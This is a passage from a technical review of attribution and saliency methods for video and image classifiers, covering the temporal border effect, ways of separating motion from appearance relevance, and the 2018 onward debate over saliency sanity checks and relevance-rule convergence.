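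The "border effect" comes from training. The architecture alone would produce the opposite pattern, because middle frames have more paths to the output than end frames, and B was negative (−0.0005) in an untrained copy of the network. The effect also does not depend on Deep Taylor Decomposition, since squared gradients on the trained network gave a B of 0.0018.

Anders and colleagues suggest that a network trained on short clips learns to compensate for the missing context by relying on the frames nearest to it. If so, clips that cover more of the video should show a weaker border effect. Without retraining the network, they varied the step between sampled frames from 1/16, which repeats a single frame 16 times, to 32. The effect was strong at small steps and weakened as the step grew. Top-five accuracy peaked at a step of 2, about one percentage point above the 60% at the training step of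 1.

I am less sure of the explanation than of the finding. When all 16 frames are identical, the end frames contain no more evidence than the middle ones, so the strong border effect must come from the learned weights, not the video. Accuracy also fell again at larger steps even though the border effect was weaker, so weakening the effect cannot be what improves accuracy. The maps led to a useful experiment but did not show which step would work best.

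Deep Taylor Decomposition also assigned slightly more relevance to the later frames of a clip than to the earlier ones, although squared gradients showed the opposite trend. Anders and colleagues slid the clip through the video in steps of eight frames and found a high slope in relevance only when the clip began at frame 0, 8 or 16. Many videos open with a title screen, which would explain why the network had learned to discount the start.

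### What is there, or how it moves

In one of the sports videos, the map for "tumbling" marked the gymnast's hands, especially where they touched the trampoline. The network may have responded to hands on a trampoline, which a single photograph could show, or to the motion of the bounce. A relevance map combines both kinds of evidence into one number for each pixel in each frame, so it can't distinguish them.

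Two neurons that look at the same position in two successive frames are enough to reproduce the ambiguity. One detects appearance in the second frame, and the other detects an increase from the first frame to the second:

- appearance = ReLU(x₂)
- change = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If the position is empty in the first frame and has the value 2 in the second, the appearance neuron and the change neuron both output 2. The z+ rule assigns all of that output to the second frame, so the two maps are identical. Repeating the second frame distinguishes the neurons, because with inputs (2, 2) the appearance neuron still outputs 2 and the change neuron outputs 0.

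### Subtracting a motionless clip

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, built their method on this idea. For each frame t of a clip x, they make a motionless clip x^(t) by repeating that frame until it fills the network's input. They explain the same class for both clips and subtract:

motion relevance in frame t = R_t(x) − R_t(x^(t))

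For the two neurons, the subtraction correctly leaves 0 for appearance and 2 for change. The procedure resembles contrastive Excitation Backprop, but its two signals come from different inputs, so each needs a full backward pass. A 16-frame clip takes 16 extra forward and backward passes.

Hiley and colleagues illustrated the method with two clips from UCF101, using a C3D network with 75% validation accuracy. In a clip of a tennis serve, the original map marked the lawn and the building as well as the player, and the subtraction left mainly the ball and the player's upper body. In a clip of pull-ups, the motion relevance was on the man's head and torso. It was concentrated in the first and last of the four frames shown, at the highest and lowest points of the exercise, and the researchers suggest that the network responds to the change of direction there. However, these were frames 1 and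 16 of the clip, where Anders and colleagues had found extra relevance in the same architecture whatever the video contained. The subtraction might remove some of this border effect, but a clip with the turning points in the middle would have been a better test.

A more fundamental problem with treating the difference as the part due to motion is that each motionless clip is a new input with its own score and distribution of relevance, so its values may not be smaller than the original's. In the pull-up clip, the subtraction left negative values on the background, the metal frame and the video's watermark. Removing the motion also changed the network's classification. It labelled the four repeated frames "wall push-ups", "golf swing", and "clean and jerk" twice, while the maps were still computed for "pull-ups". Hiley and colleagues call the result an approximation and do not test it quantitatively.

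### Selecting relevance that changes

In 2020 the same group replaced the method. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, object that the motionless clips are unlike anything the network has seen, and that the cost grows with the number of frames. Their new method, selective relevance, needs only the original map R. It passes a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, along the time axis to approximate the rate at which relevance changes at each point. It then keeps the original value wherever this rate is high:

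R_selected = { r in R : G_t(r) > nσ }

G_t is the filter's output, σ is its standard deviation, and n is a number the user chooses. As printed, the condition has no absolute value, so it would keep rising relevance and drop falling relevance.

The step adds less than a millisecond or so, fast enough for a live webcam. However, it selects relevance on things that move, even if the network recognised them by their shape, whereas the subtraction was meant to isolate relevance due to motion. For example, a network that scores every frame separately and averages the scores cannot use motion. If it recognises a ball that crosses the picture, the relevance at each point on the ball's path still rises and falls as the ball passes, so selective relevance would keep the ball. Conversely, a network that recognises a wheel by its steady spinning may give the wheel constant relevance, which the filter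 would discard.

Hiley and colleagues tested it on 1,010 videos from UCF101, again with C3D. They computed optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames, and measured precision, which they define as the share of positively relevant pixels that also had positive flow.

| Map | All relevance | Selected relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2% | 36.1% |
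| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.5% | – |

The selection therefore moves the maps towards moving pixels. This test uses flow in place of a bounding box, so it measures localisation rather than faithfulness. Guided backpropagation did best without selection, but Hiley and colleagues doubt that its maps represent the network, because they share only 2.8% of their area with Deep Taylor Decomposition and 1.0% with Grad-CAM, while those two methods share 36.6% with each other. Overlap also depends on how much area each map covers, so two broad maps will overlap more than a broad one and a sparse one.

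The paper's most ambitious claim is that C3D relies mainly on context. Selection kept only 10.5% of the relevance from Deep Taylor Decomposition and 2.6% of that from Grad-CAM, so about 90% or more was roughly constant over time. But the experiment used a threshold of four standard deviations, and in any set of numbers at most one in sixteen can lie farther than that from the average. A map that marks most of the picture must therefore lose most of its positions, whether or not the network uses motion. Grad-CAM's map also had only two time steps for 16 frames, so it could hardly change quickly. The network may well rely on context, but these percentages do not measure how much. Hiley and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs tuning for each task and is probably subjective.

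### How far influence travels between frames

To use long movements, a network has to combine frames that are far apart. In *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the distance over which networks combine frames. The networks they studied produce a class score at every frame and average the scores into one label. For the score at frame i, they run contrastive LRP back to the input and add up the relevance in each frame j. The sums a_ij form a square table with one row per score.

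The temporal range of frame i is the length of the shortest run of consecutive frames that includes i and contains at least 97.5% of the relevance in its row. Suppose the row for the fourth of eight frames is (0, 1, 10, 60, 20, 8, 1, 0). Frames 3 to 6 contain 98 of the 100 points, and no shorter run reaches 97.5%, so the range is 4. A video's range is the average over its frames, weighted by their positive class scores.

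Fan and colleagues state that each row adds up to the class score because LRP conserves relevance. This holds for plain LRP, but contrastive relevance sums to zero before the negative values are removed. The error does not affect the range, which depends only on proportions.

They compared two networks with a ResNet-50 design. I3D uses 3D convolutions, while TAM2D is a two-dimensional network with added modules that mix neighbouring frames at the same position and channel. The videos came from Kinetics, which covers 400 human activities, and Something-Something, which covers 174 interactions with objects and offers few clues in the background. They sampled frames evenly across each whole video.

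| Network and input | Kinetics: accuracy | Kinetics: range | Something-Something: accuracy | Something-Something: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, 8 frames | 69.6% | 5.5 | 58.9% | 6.5 |
| TAM2D, 8 frames | 70.5% | 4.2 | 60.2% | 6.0 |
| I3D, 16 frames | 72.5% | 6.6 | 62.2% | 8.2 |
| TAM2D, 16 frames | 73.1% | 4.9 | 63.0% | 7.3 |

The range is longer on Something-Something, as expected if its actions depend more on movement. TAM2D has a shorter range than I3D in every column but is slightly more accurate. Across 15 networks on reduced versions of the datasets, the correlation between range and accuracy was close to zero. With 16 frames of input, widening TAM2D's temporal filters from 3 to 7 frames raised the range from 8.0 to 13.4 and left accuracy about the same (68.6% and 68.1%).

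When the input doubled from 8 to 16 frames, the range of frames I3D drew on for each Kinetics prediction grew by only about one frame. That range therefore covered a smaller share of the video, 41% instead of 69%.

Unlike most researchers working on 3D networks, Fan and colleagues checked their maps by changing the input. For each prediction, they kept a window of frames and replaced all earlier frames with the window's first frame and all later frames with its last. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, even for networks that take 32 frames. Windows set by the measured range gave matching results. This is good evidence that, at least on average, the measured range reflects the frames the networks use.

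The final label can still depend on the whole video because it averages predictions from all of it. Fan and colleagues suspected that this averaging removes the need for long-range connections. They retrained 16-frame networks with fewer predictions in the average, and the range grew as the number of predictions fell. This supports their explanation and means that the short ranges result from a common design choice, not a limit of convolution.

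They also compared the range with human judgements about which actions need temporal information, and found little agreement. For I3D on Something-Something, most classes had a range between 7.7 and 8.2 frames, including actions that people could recognise from a still picture. This could mean that the network learns much the same connections for every action. But relevance can pass between frames without representing movement. For example, a network could use three neighbouring frames to detect a plate that a hand hides in one of them. It would have a temporal range of three but use only appearance.

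Fan and colleagues report in their main text that the first and last frames contribute more on Kinetics, where the frames are evenly spaced. But in their appendix they say that evenly spaced frames favour the middle, and they attribute extra weight at the ends to the larger differences between the ends of a run of consecutive frames. These accounts conflict, so it is hard to say whether Fan and colleagues reproduced the border effect that Anders and colleagues saw.

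### Maps built from activations

Other methods for 3D networks fully or partly avoid backward rules. *Saliency Tubes* (2019) extends class activation maps to video. It uses the values in a feature vector to select useful activation volumes from a late 3D-convolutional layer, then fuses them into one volume. When enlarged to the size of the clip, this volume looks like a tube that follows the marked region through time. The method can also produce tubes for individual features to show where each was active.

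The tube has the same coarse resolution as the layer it comes from, in both time and space. C3D ends with two time steps, so each cell covers eight frames and a tube cannot show which half of a tennis swing mattered. The tube also records only activation, so it cannot distinguish a feature that responds to a racket from one that responds to a swing when both activate in the same place.

*Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (2019) works back through the whole network instead of stopping at one layer. At each depth, it selects the kernels (convolutional filters) that are informative for the chosen class by following their connections to strongly activated features in the layer already examined. The method is closer to the winner-take-all search of Selective Tuning than to LRP because it selects features rather than dividing a fixed total among them. It works with grouped and branched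 convolutions, and the paper demonstrates it on six networks and five datasets. The resulting pyramid can show at which depth a network's class-specific features appear, but someone would still have to check whether each feature represents an object or a movement.

### Hiding pixels and freezing frames

Perturbation methods can separate appearance from motion more directly, because an experimenter can remove movement and leave appearance in place. Early video versions did not do this. Li and colleagues introduced STEP in 2021. Like the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues, it searches for a mask of a set area that keeps the class score high. The mask spans the pixels of every frame, and one term of the objective encourages it to form connected regions across space and time. The resulting single mask, like a relevance map, does not show whether the evidence in a region is appearance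 or motion.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, search for two masks at once. Their example is a kitchen robot whose network recognises "put down plate". If the network relies on the plate, it may fail when a hand covers the plate. If it relies on the downward movement, it may fail when someone lowers something else. The appearance mask M_a has a value for every pixel of every frame, and the motion mask M_m has one value per frame. They act on a clip x in two steps:

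1. Outside the appearance mask, a heavily blurred copy x̃ replaces the picture, which gives M_a ⊙ x + (1 − M_a) ⊙ x̃.
2. Wherever the motion mask is off, a copy of the nearest frame that is still on replaces the frame.

The second step freezes the movement without adding anything unnatural to the picture. Hiley and colleagues' motionless clips use the same technique, but this method measures how much the movement contributed from the network's score instead of a second relevance map. Keeping or replacing a frame is a binary choice with no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation when computing how to adjust the masks.

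The networks in the kitchen experiments have separate outputs for verbs and nouns. The search raises the probability of both and penalizes masks larger than a set size. STEP also penalizes masks below that size, which pushes masks toward it even when a smaller one would be enough. A further penalty applies when the appearance mask marks frames that the motion mask has already replaced.

The noun is meant to guide the appearance mask and the verb the motion mask, but the separation is incomplete. Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly each output influenced each mask at the end of the search. The verb's typical influence on the appearance mask was 0.85 times the noun's, and the noun's influence on the motion mask was 1.23 times the verb's. The motion mask is therefore best read as the set of frames whose replacement hurts the prediction, since replacing a frame can also remove an object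 visible only there.

### What the separate masks achieve

Vasu and colleagues adapted the deletion and insertion curves into two pairs, one made by removing or restoring pixels and the other by freezing or releasing frames. The table gives the areas under these curves for TSM, a convolutional network, on EPIC-Kitchens-55 (cooking videos from a body-worn camera) and Something-Something. Both baselines have an added motion mask, and the last two columns give the share of pixels and frames that each method kept. "Extremal" stands for extremal perturbations.

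| Dataset and method | Pixel deletion | Frame deletion | Pixel insertion | Frame insertion | Pixels | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, Extremal | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 50% | 62% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, STEP | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 70% | 90% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, two masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 10% | 25% |
| Something-Something, Extremal | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 52% | 64% |
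| Something-Something, STEP | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 79% | 87% |
| Something-Something, two masks | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 23% | 22% |

On EPIC-Kitchens, freezing the frames chosen by the new method lowered the verb's probability far more than freezing those chosen by the baselines, with an area of 0.21 against 0.50 for the better of the two. The masks were also much smaller. STEP did better on insertion, which Vasu and colleagues attribute to the size of its masks. Their argument is that once a small mask has restored all its pixels, its curve goes flat, while a larger mask that starts with the same pixels continues to rise. If a₁ and a₂ are the areas of the two masks and the second curve rises with a slope of at least σ, the larger mask gains at least

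½σ(a₂ − a₁)²

which is the area of the triangle between the curves.

The assumptions behind this proof are hard to reconcile. The smaller mask counts as faithful only if the pixels outside it add nothing until the whole clip is restored, but some of those pixels must add something when the larger mask restores them. Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that no real mask meets their definition, and they ran a test that doesn't rely on it. They built artificial masks in which a fixed fraction of positions came from the top of a gradient ranking and the rest were random. With the fraction at 0.9, enlarging the mask from 5% to 60% of the clip raised the insertion area from 0.314 to 0.505 and lowered the deletion area only from 0.242 to 0.218, so insertion does depend more on mask size. Part of that gain may be deserved, though, because a mask twelve times larger with the same fraction also contains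 twelve times as many highly ranked positions. The argument applies to masks whose values are nearly all on or off, and a saliency map that ranks every pixel has no size in this sense.

Frame deletion can be misleadingly low because both frame curves use a clip already blurred outside the appearance mask. A poor appearance mask could therefore lower the score before any frame is frozen. This seems not to have happened on EPIC-Kitchens, because frame insertion was high and the chosen frames alone preserved the predicted verb in 98% of clips. On Something-Something, the chosen frames preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips, compared with 55% for extremal perturbations. When deletion and insertion are both low, the score may have been low throughout. When Vasu and colleagues weakened the penalty that ties the masks together, frame deletion on Something-Something improved from 0.209 to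 0.026, but frame insertion fell from 0.395 to 0.042. They conclude that low deletion alone is not evidence of a good explanation.

The weaker result is on the dataset where separating movement from appearance matters most, since some of its classes differ only in whether a hand pushes an object left or right. Its labels do not split into verbs and nouns, so Vasu and colleagues instead guided the motion mask to follow optical flow. In a test on 50 clips, removing this guidance lowered the mask's correlation with flow from 0.37 to −0.21 and the frame insertion score from 0.334 to 0.186. Some of the agreement between the mask and visible movement therefore comes from the method rather than the network.

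The masks are more convincing as a way to find suspicious cases. For "wash" in a second set of kitchen videos, the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of the 8 frames, while the network remained about 90% confident. The network may recognise washing from the sink and the running water. There were only five such clips, and Vasu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, testable by freezing the whole clip.

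Each search takes 500 steps, or 11.7 seconds per clip with TSM, about the same as STEP. Processing eight clips together reduces this to roughly 2 seconds. Relevance propagation needs far less computation. Vasu and colleagues compared their method only with extremal perturbations, STEP and a single-mask version of it, not with LRP or Excitation Backprop, so it is unknown how much the extra time improves accuracy.

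## Do the maps depend on the network? The dispute from 2018

Vasu and colleagues found their masks by running the network on altered clips, so each mask reflects how that network responds. A map made by a backward pass may not, because the rules of the pass may discard so much of the signal that the map depends mainly on the picture. Such a map can still look sensible. From 2018, researchers checked for this by damaging a network and seeing whether its maps changed.

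### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues started with the output layer and worked down until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. Once the output layer is random, the class scores are meaningless, so a map that explains them should change.

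The second test used a new network, trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Four measures compared the maps:

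- the rank correlation between the pixels' absolute values
- the same correlation with the signs kept
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch and equals 1 for identical maps
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in each map

On all four, gradient maps compared with random noise averaged within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing the test. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps appeared not to change at all, even with every weight randomised. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps with trained and random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

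Part of this result was an error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both methods' maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In the paper's own run on VGG-16, randomising the last layer still left the guided backpropagation map unchanged, which is enough to show that the map does not explain the class score.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, but with the signs kept it fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so for a white digit on a black background the map is zero outside the digit whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found that even multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves its structure visible. A reader who looks only at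 the bright areas could therefore mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but do not prove it.

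### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a mathematical reason for the failure. They studied a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, all with random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class it starts from.

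A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 1) is enough to see why. Suppose there are four filters, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch, so only they are active. Suppose also that each filter comes in two copies, one connected to the class score with a weight of +1 and the other with −1. The three backward rules then give:

- **Gradient:** both copies of the two active filters send a signal, and these cancel to (0, 0).
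- **Deconvnet:** the positive copies of all four filters send a signal, and these also cancel to (0, 0).
- **Guided backpropagation:** only the positive copies of the two active filters send a signal, and (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is the patch.

For the patch (1, −1), guided backpropagation would return (1, −1). The active filters are those that point roughly the same way as the patch, so their sum resembles it. With random weights, the sums for the gradient and the deconvnet do not cancel exactly, so both methods produce noise.

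With max-pooling, the deconvnet also begins to reconstruct the image. The largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from an active neuron, so the recorded switches send the signal mostly to active filters. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, adding a pooling layer to a random network changed its deconvnet map from noise to a recognisable cat.

Small filters make the reconstruction practical. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 weights, and by the paper's estimate, on the order of a thousand such filters bring the error below 0.1. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes the whole picture as input, and such a layer needs far more neurons. Even with 70,000 neurons and a picture reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, its reconstruction was worse than that of a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

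The proof does not cover trained networks, whose filters no longer point in every direction. Nie and colleagues argue that these networks rebuild only part of the input image, because trained filters block patches without edges or other learned patterns. They also argue that the result hardly depends on the class, because the neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar distributions of weights and so should produce similar maps. This last step is not rigorous, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights but have the large ones on different inputs.

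Their experiments support the conclusion better than this argument does. In VGG-16, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map whether the fully connected layers were trained or random, while each additional trained convolutional stage removed more of the background. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet.

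Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network, but mainly on its convolutional layers. Its maps show which parts of the picture pass through those layers, and contain little information about how the last layers use those parts to choose a class.

### Why the starting class fades

The z+ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only, has no extra ReLU on the backward pass, but it can lose the class in another way. Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Applied to any starting signal v, it gives

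cγᵀv = (γᵀv) c

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the start affects the scale of the map, and possibly its sign, but not its pattern.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and the probabilities of moving down are the same at each step. The first neuron sends 0.7 of its signal to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron sends 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The matrix is therefore [[0.7, 0.3], [0.4, 0.6]]. The table follows two classes that start on different neurons. The difference is between their values on the first neuron, and a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

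| Layers passed | Start on class 1 | Start on class 2 | Difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| 10 | (0.571431, 0.428569) | (0.571425, 0.428575) | 0.000006 | 1.000 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the maps by 0.3, and both maps approach (4/7, 3/7). Each step mixes the two signals, and there are no negative weights to separate them again.

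The theorem requires the matrices to stay bounded and converge to limits in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns without negative entries are orthogonal only when the two upper neurons share no inputs. This would happen in the example if each neuron passed its whole signal to the one directly below, and the two classes would then stay separate through any number of layers.

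A real network has finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. If each neuron instead sent 0.9 of its signal to the one directly below and 0.1 to the other, every layer would multiply the difference by 0.8, and about a tenth of it would remain after ten layers. Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The products converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications they were indistinguishable from rank one at the computer's precision.

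### Measuring the loss in real networks

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors and propagated them backward using each method's rule. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the results from two different starting vectors. They used five random starting vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

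DeepLIFT and the basic rule of LRP did not converge. For all the other methods tested, the cosine reached at least 0.99, though convergence was weaker on VGG-16 for the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4. The converging methods included the z+ rule (and with it Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop), the more common αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine for the z+ rule was within a millionth of 1.

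The theorem explains this only for rules without negative entries. For α = 2, β = 1, the evidence is experimental. Guided backpropagation fails for the reason Nie and colleagues gave. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, CAM, Grad-CAM and perturbation methods avoid this problem because they don't change the rule for the backward pass in this way, though they can have other faults.

DeepLIFT does change the rule. It compares the activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back, keeping positive and negative relevance separate but letting each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that negative relevance is what preserves information about the class.

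A cosine of 1 does not prove that two Excitation Backprop maps are the same, which matters for localisation. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine separately at each position, across the channels. An Excitation Backprop map consists of the total relevance at each position, and these totals can differ between two signals that point in the same direction at every position.

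A more direct test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one picture of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the absolute differences between them summed to only 0.000371.

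They suggest several reasons why people had not noticed. There is no known correct map to compare with, so a strange map looks like a fault in the network. Most pictures in the usual datasets contain one kind of object. The loss may also not matter in some applications. For instance, local features are enough to recognise Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, which contains little evidence for anything else.

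### Stopping early and subtracting

Excitation Backprop usually stops at an intermediate layer, which limits the number of multiplications. In the example, a difference of 0.0081 remains after four layers, more than a thousand times what remains after ten. Convergence also depends on the type of layer. A fully connected layer can mix signals from the whole picture. A convolution one cell wide moves relevance only between channels at the same position, so the total at each position stays the same. Wider filters spread relevance to neighbouring positions, but Sixt and colleagues note that convergence across the picture is slower than in fully connected layers.

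Stopping the backward pass early helps little when the fully connected layers have already removed the difference between classes. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers at the top, and Rebuffi and colleagues had found almost identical maps for different classes at every layer they examined. In a network with average pooling and one fully connected layer, the plain map at the last convolution still depends on the positive weights of the chosen class.

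Contrast subtracts the map for "not this class", which keeps the part of the signal that differs between the two. The two starting vectors in the example differ by (1, −1). After ten layers, their difference is about (0.000006, −0.000006). Rescaling it gives (1, −1) again, so a tiny difference works as well as a large one in the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues subtract just below the output and carry the difference down, which also avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers at the end.

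With more than two neurons, the difference can lose its shape as well as its size. Suppose the probabilities for three neurons are

[[0.6, 0.3, 0.1], [0.3, 0.4, 0.3], [0.1, 0.3, 0.6]]

After three layers, a contrast of (1, −1, 0) becomes about (0.063, −0.001, −0.062), and a contrast of (1, 0, −1) becomes (0.125, 0, −0.125). The two started with different rivals but are almost the same after rescaling. With enough layers, contrast produces only one pattern and its negative, and every class gets one or the other.

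Sixt and colleagues raise a similar objection but do not measure it separately. They acknowledge that contrastive Excitation Backprop increases class sensitivity, but argue that more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. For contrastive LRP, they compare the result to the tiny difference between the cat and spaniel maps and conclude that convergence remains.

They are right about the mathematics, but the size of that difference does not reliably show whether it is useful. Gu and colleagues' contrastive maps for eight neurons in VGG-16 marked different animals, so more than two patterns survived the network's convolutional layers. Contrast also improved results in the pointing game, which suggests that enough information survives at the depths where people use the method.

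Recurrent networks add multiplications at each time step. Sixt and colleagues expect non-negative rules to converge in these networks too, but they did not test this. If they are right, the plain maps that Bargal and colleagues computed through an LSTM should contain less information about the class in early frames than in later ones, because the signal passes back through more copies of the LSTM to reach the early frames.

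### Tasks that make a random network look right

A map might stay the same after randomisation because of the pictures used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network can respond to the digit, and a trained network has to use it, so a good method could correctly mark the digit in both cases. The choice of task is a confounder, in the language of causal inference, because it affects both the trained network and the test pictures.

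They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should use something that a random network would not single out. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape.

A third task joined two small photographs. One determined the label and showed an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola. The other showed something irrelevant, such as a baboon or a payphone. A ResNet-18 learned the task with about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso for the trained network, but marked both halves for a random one.

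This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned, but it doesn't show that the method can separate classes. A baboon is irrelevant in every picture of the third task, so the convolutional layers can learn to block it, and Nie and colleagues' account predicts that it will then disappear from the map. A harder test would put an espresso and a banana in the same picture and compute a map for each. Yona and Greenfeld also judge the maps from examples, without a similarity score.

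They conclude more broadly that randomisation tests may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, because both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass when the task is suitable.

### What should survive randomisation

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. They began with a conflict between two tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test. But they did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the other test, which replaced the highest-ranked patches of each picture with blurred copies.

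One cause is the similarity measure. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and returned new noise each time would therefore appear to be among the most sensitive of all. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration agrees, since two unrelated noise maps had an average SSIM of 0.00023. Raw gradients are noisy, and the test rewards them for it.

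The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest, and found that LRP maps still marked features such as a fish's outline and a golf ball, and left lake and grass unmarked.

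Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and both feed a neuron with random weights. Their theorem limits the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one to at most about 3%. A map that follows contributions will therefore keep marking the places where activations were large.

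Skip connections preserve even more when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, because most of its relevance travelled through the skip connection, and a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Several of these researchers, including Binder, Montavon and Samek, had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise is easy to verify. They accept that a map should change when the network changes. They propose using the test only as a yes-or-no check, because beyond some point a larger change does not mean a better map.

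The conflict between the two tests may also have a simpler cause. A map that always marks the main object of an ImageNet picture can do well in the blurring test without depending on the class, as in Gu and colleagues' masking test. The same map will fail the other test, which randomises the layers that determine the class. Both results would be correct, because the tests measure different properties.

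Top-down randomisation is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. Low similarity cannot establish this, because noise produces it too. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still listed failed sanity checks as the typical fault of methods that modify the backward rule, citing guided backpropagation as an example.

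*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises earlier theories for describing known failures without predicting new ones. It proposes that these maps represent the input information used in a decision, rather than score how much each input mattered. The paper also notes that the maps can reveal when a network relies on misleading cues, and its proposal would explain how they do this despite failing randomisation tests.

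### Which objections apply to which rule

The objection of Sixt and colleagues stands for the z+ rule when it is used throughout an ordinary classifier, and so for plain Excitation Backprop. Neither reply accounts for the random-class test, which changes no weights and so does not depend on what survives randomisation. Shared features could make the maps for two classes overlap, but they do not explain why the maps are almost identical when gradient-based maps of the same network are not. The rule's good score on the artificial scenes of CLEVR-XAI is compatible with this, because the question changed the activations themselves in that benchmark.

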